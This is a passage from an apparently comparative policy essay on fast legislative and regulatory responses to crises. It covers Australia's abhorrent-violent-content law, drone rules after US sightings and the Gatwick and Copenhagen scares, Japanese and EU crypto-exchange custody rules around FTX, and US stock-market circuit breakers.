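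The worry about copycats was reasonable. eSafety acknowledged that an English court heard evidence about the Wakeley video when it sentenced Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls in Southport in July 2024. Geoblocking the video in Australia could not stop people in England from watching it, though someone determined to find it might have found it on another site anyway.

### Dates and tests

| Date | Christchurch, 2019 Act | Wakeley, Online Safety Act |
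|---|---|---|
| Wide publicity | 15 March 2019 | 15 April 2024 |
| First official act | Talks with internet providers soon after the attack | 15 April 2024 (email to X) |
| First binding measure | 6 April 2019 | 16 April 2024 (removal notices) |
| First enforcement | By October 2019 (notices over the Halle footage) | 16 April 2024 (the same notices) |

Three weeks is very fast for a statute, but New Zealand's censor banned the video after three days. Australia acted as quickly over the Wakeley stabbing video only because it already had a law in place.

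The 2019 Act only partly addressed the cause. It punishes slow removal, but Facebook had blocked most copies without that threat, and the Act doesn't require a platform to notice a live attack that nobody reports. The Act worked mainly on small sites. By October 2021 eSafety had sent 24 notices about 15 items, most of them versions of the Christchurch video, and services had removed 13 of the items. None of the notices went to a major platform, because an informal request was enough.

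eSafety treats the small number of notices as a sign of deterrence, the same ambiguous evidence that FOSTA left behind. Here there is something firmer, since several services said that the risk of prosecution was their only reason for removing material. The regulator's account mentions no actual prosecution, however, and the meaning of "expeditious" appears to remain untested in court. An eSafety official told a parliamentary inquiry that the vagueness was useful, because small services sometimes needed weeks to respond, according to ZDNet's *eSafety thinks online platforms have done well in removing abhorrent violent content*.

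The Act remains in force, and Parliament extended its purpose in 2021. The government now plans a general duty of care for platforms, which is closer to Britain's Online Safety Act, and will keep the existing removal schemes. The parliamentary inquiry that reviewed the Act reported in December 2021 and recommended a regular forum with industry. The Australian Government (2026) replied in May 2026 that too much time had passed for a substantive response. The 2019 Act required a review but did not require the government to respond to it, whereas Romano's plan would have forced a vote. The government still legislates quickly after an attack, despite the criticism of 2019. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in December 2025, it released a draft bill on hate and extremism on 12 January and planned to pass it the following week, according to the Law Council of Australia's *Combatting Antisemitism,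 Hate and Extremism Bill* (2026).

Harm to innocent people is the hardest test to apply. The campaign group Digital Rights Watch warned that heavy penalties could lead platforms to bury decades of footage from activists and journalists, according to ZDNet. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened. New Zealand's department must publish the number of take-down notices it issues each year and list the notices that hosts obeyed, with the reasons for each. In Australia, eSafety (2026) disclosed in response to a freedom-of-information request that it had issued 38 notices under the power it used against X, half of them in the last six months of 2025. The document does not show what the posts contained.

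## Drones: registration in 2015 and Gatwick in 2018

The gunman's own video proved that the Christchurch attack had happened, but after drone scares governments have often had to act on witnesses' accounts of lights in the sky. Investigators later traced some of those lights to aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. The United States made hobbyists register their drones in 2015 after many such reports. Britain widened the no-fly zones around its airports after sightings shut Gatwick, near London, in December 2018.

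### A register in two months

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, received 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014. It had received another 1,133 by early December 2015, according to the FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015). In June, drones entered closed airspace over a Californian wildfire and grounded four firefighting aircraft for two and a half hours. But no single event prompted the registration rule. With Christmas approaching, the agency expected Americans to acquire about 800,000 new drones in the last quarter of the year.

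On 19 October the government announced that hobbyists would have to register, asked for comments and set up a task force of drone makers, retailers and aviation groups. The task force reported a month later. Three weeks later, according to AIN's *FAA Unveils Small UAS Aircraft Registry* (2015), the FAA unveiled an interim final rule, which took effect on 21 December. Anyone flying a drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (250 grams to 25 kilograms) outdoors had to register online, pay five dollars and mark the drone with a number. Penalties for not registering included up to three years in prison.

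To show good cause for skipping consultation, the FAA had to find that consultation was "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It argued that waiting would let many new owners fly untrained and untraceable. It also said that reports had "escalated at an increasing rate" in recent months, but its own monthly count peaked at 193 in August and fell to 96 in November. The November figure was still nearly three times that of a year earlier. The reports were also unverified. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' association, reviewed 764 of them in 2015 and found only 27 that described a near miss.

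The FAA also argued that the law already required every aircraft to be registered and that the agency's paper system could not handle hundreds of thousands of drones, so an online form would spare owners a burden. But the FAA had never made hobbyists use the paper system, and it treated this as existing practice when it estimated the rule's costs.

### Taylor v. Huerta

John Taylor, a hobbyist from the Washington area, filed a challenge on 24 December 2015, three days after the rule took effect. He relied on section 336 of a 2012 act, in which Congress had barred the FAA from making rules about model aircraft. The act defined these as unmanned aircraft that people fly for recreation and keep in sight, which covered most hobby drones.

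The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Taylor on 19 May 2017. JD Supra's *A Simple Case of Statutory Interpretation* quotes the court's central reasoning, that Congress had banned rules about model aircraft and the registration rule was one, so it was unlawful as applied to them. The FAA had argued that it was only enforcing the old duty to register all aircraft, but according to Lawfare, the court disagreed because the rule created new requirements, fees and penalties. The FAA had also argued that registration served the 2012 act's aim of improving aviation safety. Judge Brett Kavanaugh answered that Congress was free to amend its ban but that the court had to follow the statute as written.

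The FAA lost because it lacked the legal authority for the rule, not because of its good cause claim, so a year of consultation would not have changed the outcome. It went ahead despite knowing this risk, as people had raised section 336 in their comments and the FAA had responded to them in the rule itself.

By then about 760,000 hobbyists had registered, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*. In December 2017, less than seven months after the court struck down the rule, Congress restored it through a clause in the annual defence act. It repealed section 336 the following year. Congress could have settled the question of authority in 2015, but it acted only after the court ruled.

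### Remote ID

Police can use a number written on a drone only if they get hold of the drone. Remote ID is meant to fix this. Drones that comply broadcast an identifying number and their position by radio, and most new models also broadcast the operator's position. In 2016, Congress told the FAA to work on standards. The agency published a draft rule on December 31, 2019, and received more than 53,000 comments. Many people objected to a requirement that drones also send data over the internet, and the FAA dropped it from the final rule of January 2021.

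Tyler Brennan, who ran a drone-racing business, sued, arguing among other things that the broadcasts amounted to surveillance without a warrant. The same appeals court rejected his case in July 2022. Operators had to comply from September 2023, but the FAA held off enforcement until March 2024 because many could not get the equipment in time. The broadcast rule took more than four years to go from draft to enforcement, while the register took effect two months after it was announced.

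Remote ID, the slower rule, survived in court and the registration rule didn't, but this is weak evidence that slower rules hold up better, since Congress had never banned Remote ID. Consultation did remove a requirement from Remote ID that many drone users thought intrusive. Remote ID also depends on registration, because a broadcast number can be traced to an owner only if the owner has registered. It did not work well at first. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office found that many police forces knew little about Remote ID and that the FAA had not yet given them a way to look up owners on the spot.

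### Gatwick

On the evening of 19 December 2018 a security officer at Gatwick reported two drones, and the airport closed its only working runway. Further sightings kept it shut for most of the next 33 hours. The closure disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers in the week before Christmas. The army brought in counter-drone equipment. The police arrested a local couple on 21 December and released them without charge two days later.

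That weekend a senior officer said that there might never have been a drone. *Police confirm eyewitness reports of drones near Gatwick Airport* (Davies, 2018) reports that Sussex Police contradicted this the next day, citing 67 reports from the public, passengers, police and others. When the force closed its investigation in September 2019, it said that witnesses had seen drones on 12 occasions, each lasting between seven and 45 minutes, and had seen two at once on six of them, according to More Radio. The police never identified an operator, and no authenticated picture of the drones has emerged. The number of witnesses is good evidence that people saw something, but weaker evidence that it was a drone, because anyone at an airport closed because of reported drones is likely to mistake a distant light for one.

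The government acted before the police had finished investigating. Britain's ban on flying drones within 1 kilometre of airports dated only from July 2018. According to Business Airport International's *UK government extends drone 'no fly' zone near airports*, that ban was a first step while the transport department consulted on tougher measures. Ministers announced a wider zone in January 2019 and laid it before Parliament on 20 February. It took effect on 13 March, twelve weeks after the first sighting. Ministers could act this quickly because they had already consulted and could amend the order that set the limit without a new act. As with Sarbanes-Oxley, the proposal existed before the crisis that led to its adoption.

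The press release *New extended drone no-fly zone in place from today* (2019) told the public that flying within 5 kilometres of an airport was now illegal. The actual zone is a cylinder with a radius of 2 or 2.5 nautical miles (3.7 or 4.6 kilometres), plus strips 1 kilometre wide that extend 5 kilometres from the runway ends. Pilots need permission to fly a drone inside it. Researchers at Liverpool John Moores University complained that officials had explained these rules extremely poorly.

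### Could a wider zone have stopped an intruder?

Extending the no-fly limit around airports from 1 kilometre to 5 would almost certainly not have prevented the Gatwick disruption. Witnesses placed the drones at the airfield itself, where flying one was already illegal, and endangering an aircraft already carried up to five years in prison. Anyone willing to break those laws would have ignored a wider limit too. The government's planned register and online test had the same weakness. In a UK House of Commons committee's October 2019 report, *Commercial and recreational drone use in the UK*, the Civil Aviation Authority conceded that its register was for people who "choose to operate lawfully".

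A better argument for the zone didn't depend on Gatwick. The British Airline Pilots Association told the committee that 1 kilometre had been "woefully inadequate" for keeping drones away from aircraft that were landing or taking off, and that 5 kilometres was the bare minimum. That argument concerns careless hobbyists, who obey rules once they know them. The zone may also help indirectly against an intruder. The air traffic company NATS told the committee that a single system for granting permission would let the police see who was meant to be flying during an incident, and so whom to suspect.

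The police still lacked powers to act on such suspicions. Ministers had promised a bill before Gatwick and were still drafting it when the wider zone took effect. They planned to introduce it in November 2019, but a general election delayed it. The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act became law on 29 April 2021, 28 months after the Gatwick closure. It lets officers order an operator to land a drone, search people for one in certain circumstances and demand proof of registration. These powers target intruders more directly than the zone does, but an officer still has to find the operator first.

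### New Jersey and Denmark

Restrictions that last only days or weeks avoid some of these difficulties. From mid-November 2024, residents of New Jersey reported large drones at night, some of them near Picatinny Arsenal, an army research site. The FAA restricted drone flights there and over Donald Trump's golf club at Bedminster. On 16 December four federal agencies announced that more than 5,000 tips had produced about 100 leads. They attributed the sightings to lawful drones and to aeroplanes, helicopters and stars mistaken for drones. Two days later the FAA nonetheless banned drones over 22 more places in the state until 17 January 2025, which suggests that officials were responding to public anxiety as much as to danger. At the end of January the White House said that the FAA had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes.

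Denmark's scare began on 22 September 2025, when Copenhagen Airport stopped flights for nearly four hours. The next day the police blamed "a capable operator", and Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called it the most serious attack yet on the country's critical infrastructure. More sightings closed other airports. On 28 September, with European leaders due in Copenhagen that week, the government announced a ban on all civilian drone flights from 29 September to 3 October (Silk, 2025, *Denmark bans civil drones after more sightings*). The transport minister said the ban would keep people from mistaking lawful drones for hostile ones.

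Nine months later the Copenhagen police closed the case without a suspect. They could neither confirm nor rule out drones at the airport (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*). Eight of the country's twelve police districts had reached conclusions by then, and none of them could establish that there had been illegal drones (B.T.'s *Medie*, 2026).

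The first witness was an airport worker who had never seen a drone except on a screen. The police concluded that she had seen a training plane and that a second object in a colleague's video was lens flare, according to sUAS News' *The Drone That Wasn't* (2026), which drew on the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet. Another worker mistook the police helicopter, which was searching for drones, for a drone. sUAS News is a trade site that represents drone users, so it has an interest in reporting such mistakes, but the police's own findings support its account.

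The Danish armed forces are more confident about their bases. In a June 2026 review, *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer*, the defence command (Forsvarskommandoen) counted nearly 200 reports from its units in two weeks. It judged that some, backed by soldiers' observations and technical data, were real drones, and that others very probably were not. Reports rose as the forces posted more lookouts, and nobody knew how many drones normally flew over the bases, so the rise was weak evidence that more drones were flying. At first the command filed every report as a "drone incident", checked or not. It dropped that heading on 29 September, the day the national ban began, and started using a method for checking reports the next day.

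### Acting before the facts are in

The investigations at Gatwick and Copenhagen each ended after nine months without identifying a culprit, so governments could not have resolved the uncertainty by waiting for them. Ministers needed measures that would be worth having even if the sightings were false. The American register met that standard because there really were new drone owners, whatever the pilots had seen. Britain's wider zone did too, because landing aircraft needed protection whether or not a drone had been at Gatwick. Denmark's ban was harder to justify if there were no drones, but it was a modest precaution for a summit and expired after five days without needing to be repealed.

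Acts aimed at a particular culprit cannot meet that standard. On the evening of 28 September, soldiers at the Danish training area of Borris fired 43 rifle rounds at what they took for a drone. sUAS News reported that the target was probably a Norwegian airliner on its way to Billund. The defence command says no relevant flight was over Borris at that moment and thinks it unlikely that the soldiers fired at a manned aircraft. Frederiksen's talk of an attack was easier to take back, but it shaped how people interpreted later lights in the sky. Poulsen (2026) reported in *Dronerne over Københavns Lufthavn* that the police eventually regretted their wording about drones. Canadian ministers faced a similar problem after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, when the account of what ChatGPT had done changed over several months.

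Officials also need to publish what they learn so that others can judge whether the first response was right. The British record on this is poor. The First-tier Tribunal ruled in *Ian Hudson v The Information Commissioner* (2024) that Sussex Police could not refuse to say whether they held certain information about the Gatwick sightings. The transport department also withheld parts of its documents on the lessons of the incident, citing national security. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom-of-information law, rejected that claim and ordered the department to release them (ICO, *Department For Transport*, 2026).

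### Dates and tests

The table leaves out the closures of the airports themselves, which bound airlines but were part of the disruption.

| Date | US registration | Gatwick | Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide publicity | Summer 2015, with no single event | 19–20 December 2018 | 22–23 September 2025 |
| First official act | 19 October 2015 (plan announced) | 19 December 2018 (police search) | 22 September 2025 (police search) |
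| First binding measure | 21 December 2015 (registration) | 21 December 2018 (arrests); 13 March 2019 (wider zone) | 29 September 2025 (ban on flights) |
| First enforcement | No clear date, since the FAA put education first | 21 December 2018 (arrests) | None against the supposed intruder |

The new rules addressed careless flying, which was probably the more common danger, but none addressed the public's fear of a hostile operator whom nobody could find. American registration came closest to addressing a measured problem, although the FAA counted reports rather than confirmed flights.

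Americans must still register their drones, and Britain has kept its wider zone. But the barrister Richard Ryan argues in *Beyond 2019* (2026) that Britain's counter-drone strategy of October 2019, though sound for its time, is now out of date. The government has not published another, although the strategy's planning period ended about three and a half years ago.

The rule drew 760,000 registrations in seventeen months before a court struck it down. That is a large number, but it doesn't show how often a registration number led investigators to a drone's owner. British police had to wait longer for the tools, until November 2026, when the government gave them £2 million for equipment that can read drones' electronic "number plates", according to *'Nuisance drones' are in the UK government's crosshairs* (Blake, 2026).

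The worst harm to innocent people came from an arrest under existing law. Newspapers published the names and photographs of the couple held over Gatwick, and Sussex Police paid them about £200,000 in damages and legal costs in 2020. The wider zone caused less serious problems for many more people. Commercial operators told the Commons committee that permission to fly could take 21 working days, and that some airports charged for it or refused every request.

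## Crypto exchanges: Japan's rules after Mt. Gox and Europe's rules before FTX

When a crypto exchange fails, customers cannot get their money out, so officials don't have to wonder whether anything happened, as they did at Gatwick. Japan wrote stricter rules after each of two large losses, at Mt. Gox in 2014 and Coincheck in 2018. Those rules protected the Japanese customers of FTX, a much bigger exchange that collapsed in November 2022. By then the European Union had agreed the text of its own rules, which began as a response to a currency planned by Facebook, but they did not yet apply.

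### Mt. Gox and the register

A crypto exchange lets people buy and sell digital currencies such as bitcoin, and many customers leave their coins with it. Mt. Gox, in Tokyo, handled a large share of the world's bitcoin trading until February 2014, when it filed for bankruptcy after losing coins worth about $480 million. Japan had no law specifically for crypto exchanges at the time. Police arrested Mt. Gox's chief executive, Mark Karpelès, in August 2015, and in 2019 a court convicted him of falsifying records but acquitted him of embezzlement.

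The government sent a bill to parliament on 4 March 2016, two years after Mt. Gox collapsed, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. The collapse was only one reason for the bill. IFLR's *Virtual currencies* also points to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and in June 2015 told governments to register or license exchanges and make them check customers' identities. The law took effect on 1 April 2017 and required exchanges to register with the Financial Services Agency (FSA), hold a minimum amount of capital, keep their systems secure and keep customers' assets separate from their own.

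The law didn't say how exchanges should store coins. A secret number called a private key authorises transfers, so anyone who obtains the key can take the coins. On 26 January 2018 a thief used a stolen key to move 523 million units of the cryptocurrency NEM out of Coincheck, another Tokyo exchange. Euromoney's *Japan's FSA defends approach after Coincheck fraud* put the number of affected investors at 260,000. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the coins were worth ¥58 billion, almost all the customer assets Coincheck held.

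Coincheck kept the coins in a "hot wallet", which is connected to the internet, and required only one key to approve a transfer. The FSA knew of flaws in Coincheck's systems before the theft, according to the Oman Observer's *Japan's regulator conducts spot inspection on Coincheck*. The agency was still considering Coincheck's application to register, and the new law let existing exchanges keep trading in the meantime.

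The FSA ordered Coincheck to report on the theft, found the report inadequate and issued a business improvement order on 29 January. Inspectors arrived that Friday. Luckily for its customers, Coincheck had enough money of its own to repay them in March.

The agency then inspected many other exchanges and set up a study group that met 11 times between April and December 2018, according to *Regulating the crypto assets landscape in Japan* (Amaya, 2022), a presentation by a senior FSA official. Parliament passed amendments in 2019, which took effect on 1 May 2020, 27 months after the theft.

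### How segregation and cold storage protect a customer

Segregation means an exchange keeps customers' assets apart from its own. Staff can then see at once whether any are missing, and managers cannot spend them by drawing on a common pool. Since 2020, Japanese exchanges have also had to place customers' cash with a trust company or bank, which holds it for the customers' benefit.

Exchanges must keep at least 95 per cent of customers' coins in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline. They may keep the rest in hot wallets to meet daily withdrawals, but must hold the same amount of their own coins in cold storage. An exchange holding 100 bitcoin for customers could keep five in a hot wallet, with another five of its own in cold storage. If a thief emptied the hot wallet, those five would cover the loss. Moneyness' *Six reasons why FTX Japan survived while the rest of FTX burned* (2022) adds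 that an accountant must check these arrangements every year.

Keeping customers' coins separate from the exchange's own does not settle who gets them if the exchange goes bankrupt. In 2015 the Tokyo District Court held that a Mt. Gox customer could not reclaim bitcoin as property, because the Civil Code recognises ownership only of physical things. The 2019 amendments addressed this by giving customers the right to be paid before the exchange's other creditors.

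### FTX Japan

FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas and used customers' money to cover the debts of Alameda Research, a trading firm that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned. In early November 2022 a news report showed how heavily Alameda relied on FTT, a token FTX created. Customers withdrew more than $6 billion in three days, according to The Conversation. FTX stopped withdrawals on 8 November and filed for bankruptcy in the United States three days later.

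FTX Japan, a licensed exchange that FTX had bought earlier that year, stopped paying out at the same time because it depended on the group's computer systems. On 10 November the Kanto Local Finance Bureau, which supervises exchanges together with the FSA, ordered it to keep its assets in Japan and to suspend all business except returning customers' assets. The finance minister said the next day that the government wanted to stop customers' assets flowing out to affiliates, according to the FSA's *Press Conference by SUZUKI Shunichi* (2022).

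Officials had that second power only because FTX Japan was also registered to deal in derivatives, which brought it under the securities law cited in the FSA's notice, *Administrative Actions Against FTX Japan, Inc* (2022). They could not have given the same order to an exchange that only bought and sold coins. Law.asia's *Japan's crypto-asset, stablecoin and security token regulations* explains that parliament closed this gap with a 2025 act. The act took effect on 1 June 2026, three and a half years after the order.

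FTX Japan said it held ¥6.03 billion of customers' cash in trust, and 3,194 bitcoin and 16,418 ether in cold wallets, but customers still waited 15 weeks to withdraw their assets. Cuervo (2024), in *Technical Note on Regulation and Supervision of Fintech*, an International Monetary Fund study, attributes the delay to the shared computer systems, since the company had announced by 1 December that the American bankruptcy did not tie up its customers' assets. Engineers had to build a way to withdraw assets through Liquid Japan, the company's older platform, where customers opened accounts, confirmed their balances and transferred their assets. Withdrawals resumed on 21 February 2023, and by 25 April nearly 10,000 customers had taken out about ¥23.4 billion ($175 million), as Bambysheva reported.

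No other part of FTX had returned money to customers by then. The American bankruptcy estate made its first payments in February 2025, to people with claims of up to $50,000. They received about 119 per cent of what their holdings had been worth in November 2022. Bitcoin's price had risen more than fivefold since then, so a Japanese customer who got a bitcoin back in 2023 and kept it did far better than a bitcoin holder repaid by the estate.

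The Japan Times (2023) reported that, before FTX Japan paid out, the head of a Japanese stablecoin company had warned that nobody could call the rules a success until customers had their assets. The payout met that condition, but it doesn't show that the rules would have protected customers from a more determined parent company. A participant in BGIN's *Block11 Lessons from FTX Collapse and New Capital Risk Framework*, a forum discussion with the FSA, pointed out that people elsewhere in the group might have controlled the backup key to the Japanese customers' cold wallet. If so, they could have emptied it despite the 95 per cent rule.

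The rules had other weaknesses. A ruling-party lawmaker complained in an interview reported by Forkast that Japan's self-regulatory association had approved FTT for sale without warning investors of its risks. In May 2024 a thief took bitcoin worth ¥48.2 billion from another exchange, DMM Bitcoin, which replaced the coins with help from its parent group. Cold storage does little against an attacker who tricks the people who approve transfers. Japan's FSA (2026) has since noted that recent thefts do not always involve stolen keys, because attackers also deceive staff or break into an exchange's contractors.

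### Europe's rules, from Libra to FTX

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a stablecoin, which is a digital token designed to hold a steady value. It was to be backed by a reserve of ordinary currencies. European finance ministers feared that a currency from a company with more than two billion users could rival state money. In September 2020 the European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, or MiCA, which would require stablecoin issuers to hold reserves and redeem tokens on demand. It also covered exchanges, most of which fell outside EU financial law. Facebook's partners abandoned the currency in January 2022, before the law had passed.

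TerraUSD, a stablecoin with no conventional reserve, collapsed that May. It relied on traders being able to swap it for a sister token, Luna, and when they lost confidence, the two tokens lost nearly all of their combined value of about $40 billion. Negotiators for the EU's member states and parliament agreed MiCA's main terms on 30 June. The crash may have hurried them, but the 2020 proposal already required reserves that TerraUSD did not have, and MiCA would have barred issuers from offering it to the EU public.

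Officials and legislators disagreed about whether MiCA would have prevented FTX's collapse. Senior Commission official Alexandra Jour-Schroeder told a parliamentary hearing on 30 November 2022 that MiCA would not have allowed any company serving the EU to be run as FTX reportedly was, according to Competition Policy International's *European Commission Says MiCA Oversight Would Have Prevented FTX Collapse*. Ernest Urtasun, a Green member of the European Parliament, had "serious doubts" and wanted a way to block risky products quickly, Cryptonewz (2022) reported. Ondrej Kovarik, who had helped negotiate the law, told The Block that it might have reduced some of the problems but could not have fully prevented them.

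Kovarik's view seems the most sound. MiCA requires exchanges to manage conflicts of interest and keep clients' assets separate, and forbids them to use those assets for themselves. A supervisor enforcing these rules might have caught the transfers to Alameda. But taking customers' money was already a crime, and an American jury convicted Bankman-Fried of it in 2023. One more prohibition would not have deterred him. MiCA also exempts a foreign company when a European customer approaches it unprompted, so it would not have protected some customers of the Bahamian exchange.

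MiCA's custody rules are also less specific than Japan's. They set no minimum share for cold storage, though they make custodians liable for losses they cause. The law firm Freshfields doubts that MiCA's segregation duty will always keep coins out of a bankrupt custodian's estate, because that depends on whether the applicable insolvency law recognises clients as owners. Mt. Gox customers faced the same problem in the Tokyo court.

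MiCA's stablecoin rules applied from 30 June 2024 and its rules for exchanges from 30 December 2024, more than two years after FTX failed. Member states could let existing firms keep operating without a licence until 1 July 2026, much as Japan had let Coincheck trade while its application was pending.

Enforcement has been uneven. In March 2025 the German regulator, BaFin, ordered Ethena to stop offering its dollar-linked token to the public, citing serious shortcomings in its application. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, did not seek authorisation, so big exchanges stopped offering its coin for trading in Europe. An exchange licensed in one member state can serve all of them, so the whole bloc has an interest in how carefully each regulator checks applicants. In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, found that Malta's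 regulator had licensed a firm before resolving some important issues. That December the European Commission proposed that ESMA supervise crypto firms directly. In July 2026 ESMA launched a joint review of how well custodians can withstand technical failures and attacks, according to Asset Servicing Times' *ESMA launches CSA on CASPs' digital operational resilience*.

### Time or diagnosis

Japan took two years to draft its 2016 law and about 14 months to draft the stronger amendments, so the extra time did not produce a better rule. How much officials knew about the failure seems to matter more. *Japan regulates virtual currency after Bitcoin scandal* (AFP, 2016) reported that in May 2016 investors were still asking Mt. Gox's administrators to publish its data so that experts could work out what had happened. After the Coincheck theft, officials knew within days that the thief had emptied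 a hot wallet, and inspections then showed them how other exchanges worked.

Japan's 2019 amendments were a response to a theft by an outsider, whereas FTX's own managers misused customers' money. The rules still protected customers when FTX collapsed in November 2022 because they limited what anyone, including the owners, could do with the assets, rather than guarding only against outside theft. MiCA likewise began as a response to Libra, but its rules cover exchanges generally.

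When FTX failed, MiCA's text contained useful protections, but they were not yet binding. Japan's rules had been in force for two and a half years, which gave exchanges time to build the separate accounts and wallets. Officials could not have created those over a weekend, even with emergency powers.

### Dates and tests

The table leaves out orders made by bankruptcy courts.

| Date | Mt. Gox | Coincheck | FTX Japan | Libra and MiCA |
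|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide publicity | February 2014 | 26 January 2018 | 8 November 2022 | 18 June 2019 |
| First official act | February 2014 (inquiries) | 26 January 2018 (order to report) | 10 November 2022 (orders) | June 2019 (G7 working group) |
| First binding measure | August 2015 (arrest); 1 April 2017 (new law) | 26 January 2018 (order to report); 1 May 2020 (new rules) | 10 November 2022 (orders); 1 June 2026 (wider power) | 30 June 2024 (stablecoins); 30 December 2024 (exchanges) |
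| First enforcement | August 2015 (arrest) | 29 January 2018 (improvement order) | 10 November 2022 (orders) | By March 2025 (Ethena) |

Japan's custody rules best addressed the cause of harm, since customers of FTX Japan could withdraw their money. Europe's MiCA rules do not appear to have faced a comparable failure. Amaya conceded in *The crypto-asset world is sobering up* (2023) that Japan's rules did not cover every activity that had caused trouble, including some crypto lending.

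Japan's parliament has extended the country's crypto exchange rules. By June 2026 it was considering a bill to move them into the securities law and add disclosure duties and bans on unfair trading, according to Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). Regulators often use their powers, but Cuervo recommended that they also consider fines, particularly against unlicensed firms.

The rules burdened exchanges and their customers. Before FTX failed, many operators complained that the rules were holding the industry back. Cuervo thinks the rules, which also capped how much traders could borrow, probably explain part of the decline in trading. Some of the lost trading was speculation with borrowed money, which the government had meant to discourage. Nobody seems to have measured how many Japanese customers moved to unlicensed foreign exchanges, where none of these protections applied.

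## Automatic trading halts: triggers agreed before the crash

Japan's custody rules were in force well before FTX collapsed, but officials still took two days to order FTX Japan to suspend business. American stock exchanges stop trading automatically, within seconds, when share prices fall by a set amount, and restart it after a set time. The exchanges write the rules for these halts, called circuit breakers, and their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves them. Circuit breakers are the clearest working example of a pre-agreed trigger, but the exchanges have had to correct them several times.

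### Thresholds that went out of date

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell almost 23 per cent. On Tuesday the selling was so heavy that many individual stocks stopped trading, and several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating. Rumours spread that some clearing houses, which settle trades, had failed. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that markets under such strain will stop anyway, and it preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", as the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) recounts.

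In October 1988 the exchanges agreed to stop trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, then about 12 per cent, and for two hours if it fell 400, about 19 per cent. The officials who recommended the thresholds expected quarterly reviews to keep them near those percentages, but the exchanges left them unchanged for more than eight years while share prices soared. By late 1996 a fall of 4.1 per cent was enough to stop trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. Under pressure from the SEC, the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but the Dow kept rising.

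On 27 October 1997, amid a financial crisis in Asia, the Dow was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m., and the exchanges halted trading for the first time under these rules. The fall was only 4.54 per cent, which the market had matched or exceeded on 11 days since 1945. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. By 3:30 p.m. the Dow was down 550 points, which reached the second threshold and closed the market half an hour early. The Dow regained 337 points the next day. SEC staff interviewed the busiest trading firms, most of which had waited out the first halt and found it harmless but of little use. None of the traders saw much purpose in the early close.

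The problem was neglect, as regulators had worried about the thresholds since 1995. Someone has to update a pre-agreed trigger in calm years, when there is little pressure to do so. In April 1998 the exchanges switched to triggers set at falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The SEC testified that year that the percentages then under discussion would have stopped trading only in 1929 and 1987.

### The flash crash

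The new thresholds did not halt trading in the next emergency. By 2:42 p.m. on 6 May 2010 the Dow was down 3.9 per cent. It then lost another 573 points in five minutes, according to the SEC chair's Senate testimony (Schapiro, 2010), and rebounded within minutes. Some shares traded for a penny. The Dow fell about 9 per cent in total, short of the 10 per cent threshold. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have halted trading, because the exchanges had decided that threshold would not apply after 2:30 p.m., to avoid another early close like the one in 1997.

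The Dow was also the wrong measure of the crash. About 14 per cent of securities fell much further than the market as a whole, and an index of 30 companies could not show which ones. Within about two weeks, the exchanges proposed halts for individual stocks. After taking public comments, the SEC approved the rules on 10 June, 35 days after the crash. SEC (2010) announced that trading in any stock in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, would pause for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. The rules were a pilot due to end on 10 December, and in September the SEC extended them to about 500 more stocks and some investment funds.

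The SEC and the futures regulator did not publish their full findings on the crash until 1 October (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*), so they had changed the rules before they could fully explain the event. The risk of doing so was reduced because a short pause gives buyers time to return whether a faulty program or a panic has driven the price down, and the regulators could therefore choose the remedy without knowing the cause. The pilot also had an end date, as Romano would have wanted.

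### How a market-wide halt works

In 2012 the exchanges revised the market-wide rules, replacing the Dow with the S&P 500, lowering the thresholds and recalculating them daily. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and their industry advisers, describes the mechanism. From 9:30 a.m. a shared data processor receives the value of the index every second and compares it with the previous day's close. If the index is down 7 per cent, the processor sends an alert and the exchanges halt every stock for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall triggers another 15-minute halt, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. The 7 and 13 per cent halts can each happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m., so that a late fall doesn't prevent a normal close.

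The S&P 500 closed at 2,741.38 on 11 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The next day's three halt thresholds were 93, 87 and 80 per cent of that close, which People's Pundit Daily (2020) listed as 2,549.48, 2,385.00 and 2,193.10. On 12 March the index crossed the first threshold at 9:35:44 a.m. Trading stopped, and the exchanges began reopening stocks at 9:50:44. The index later fell to about 2,479, well above the second threshold, and closed about 9.5 per cent down. The thresholds for 13 March were calculated from that lower close, so the market could have fallen another 7 per cent before the next halt.

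That was one of four halts in eight trading days. The table gives each day's falls from the previous close.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

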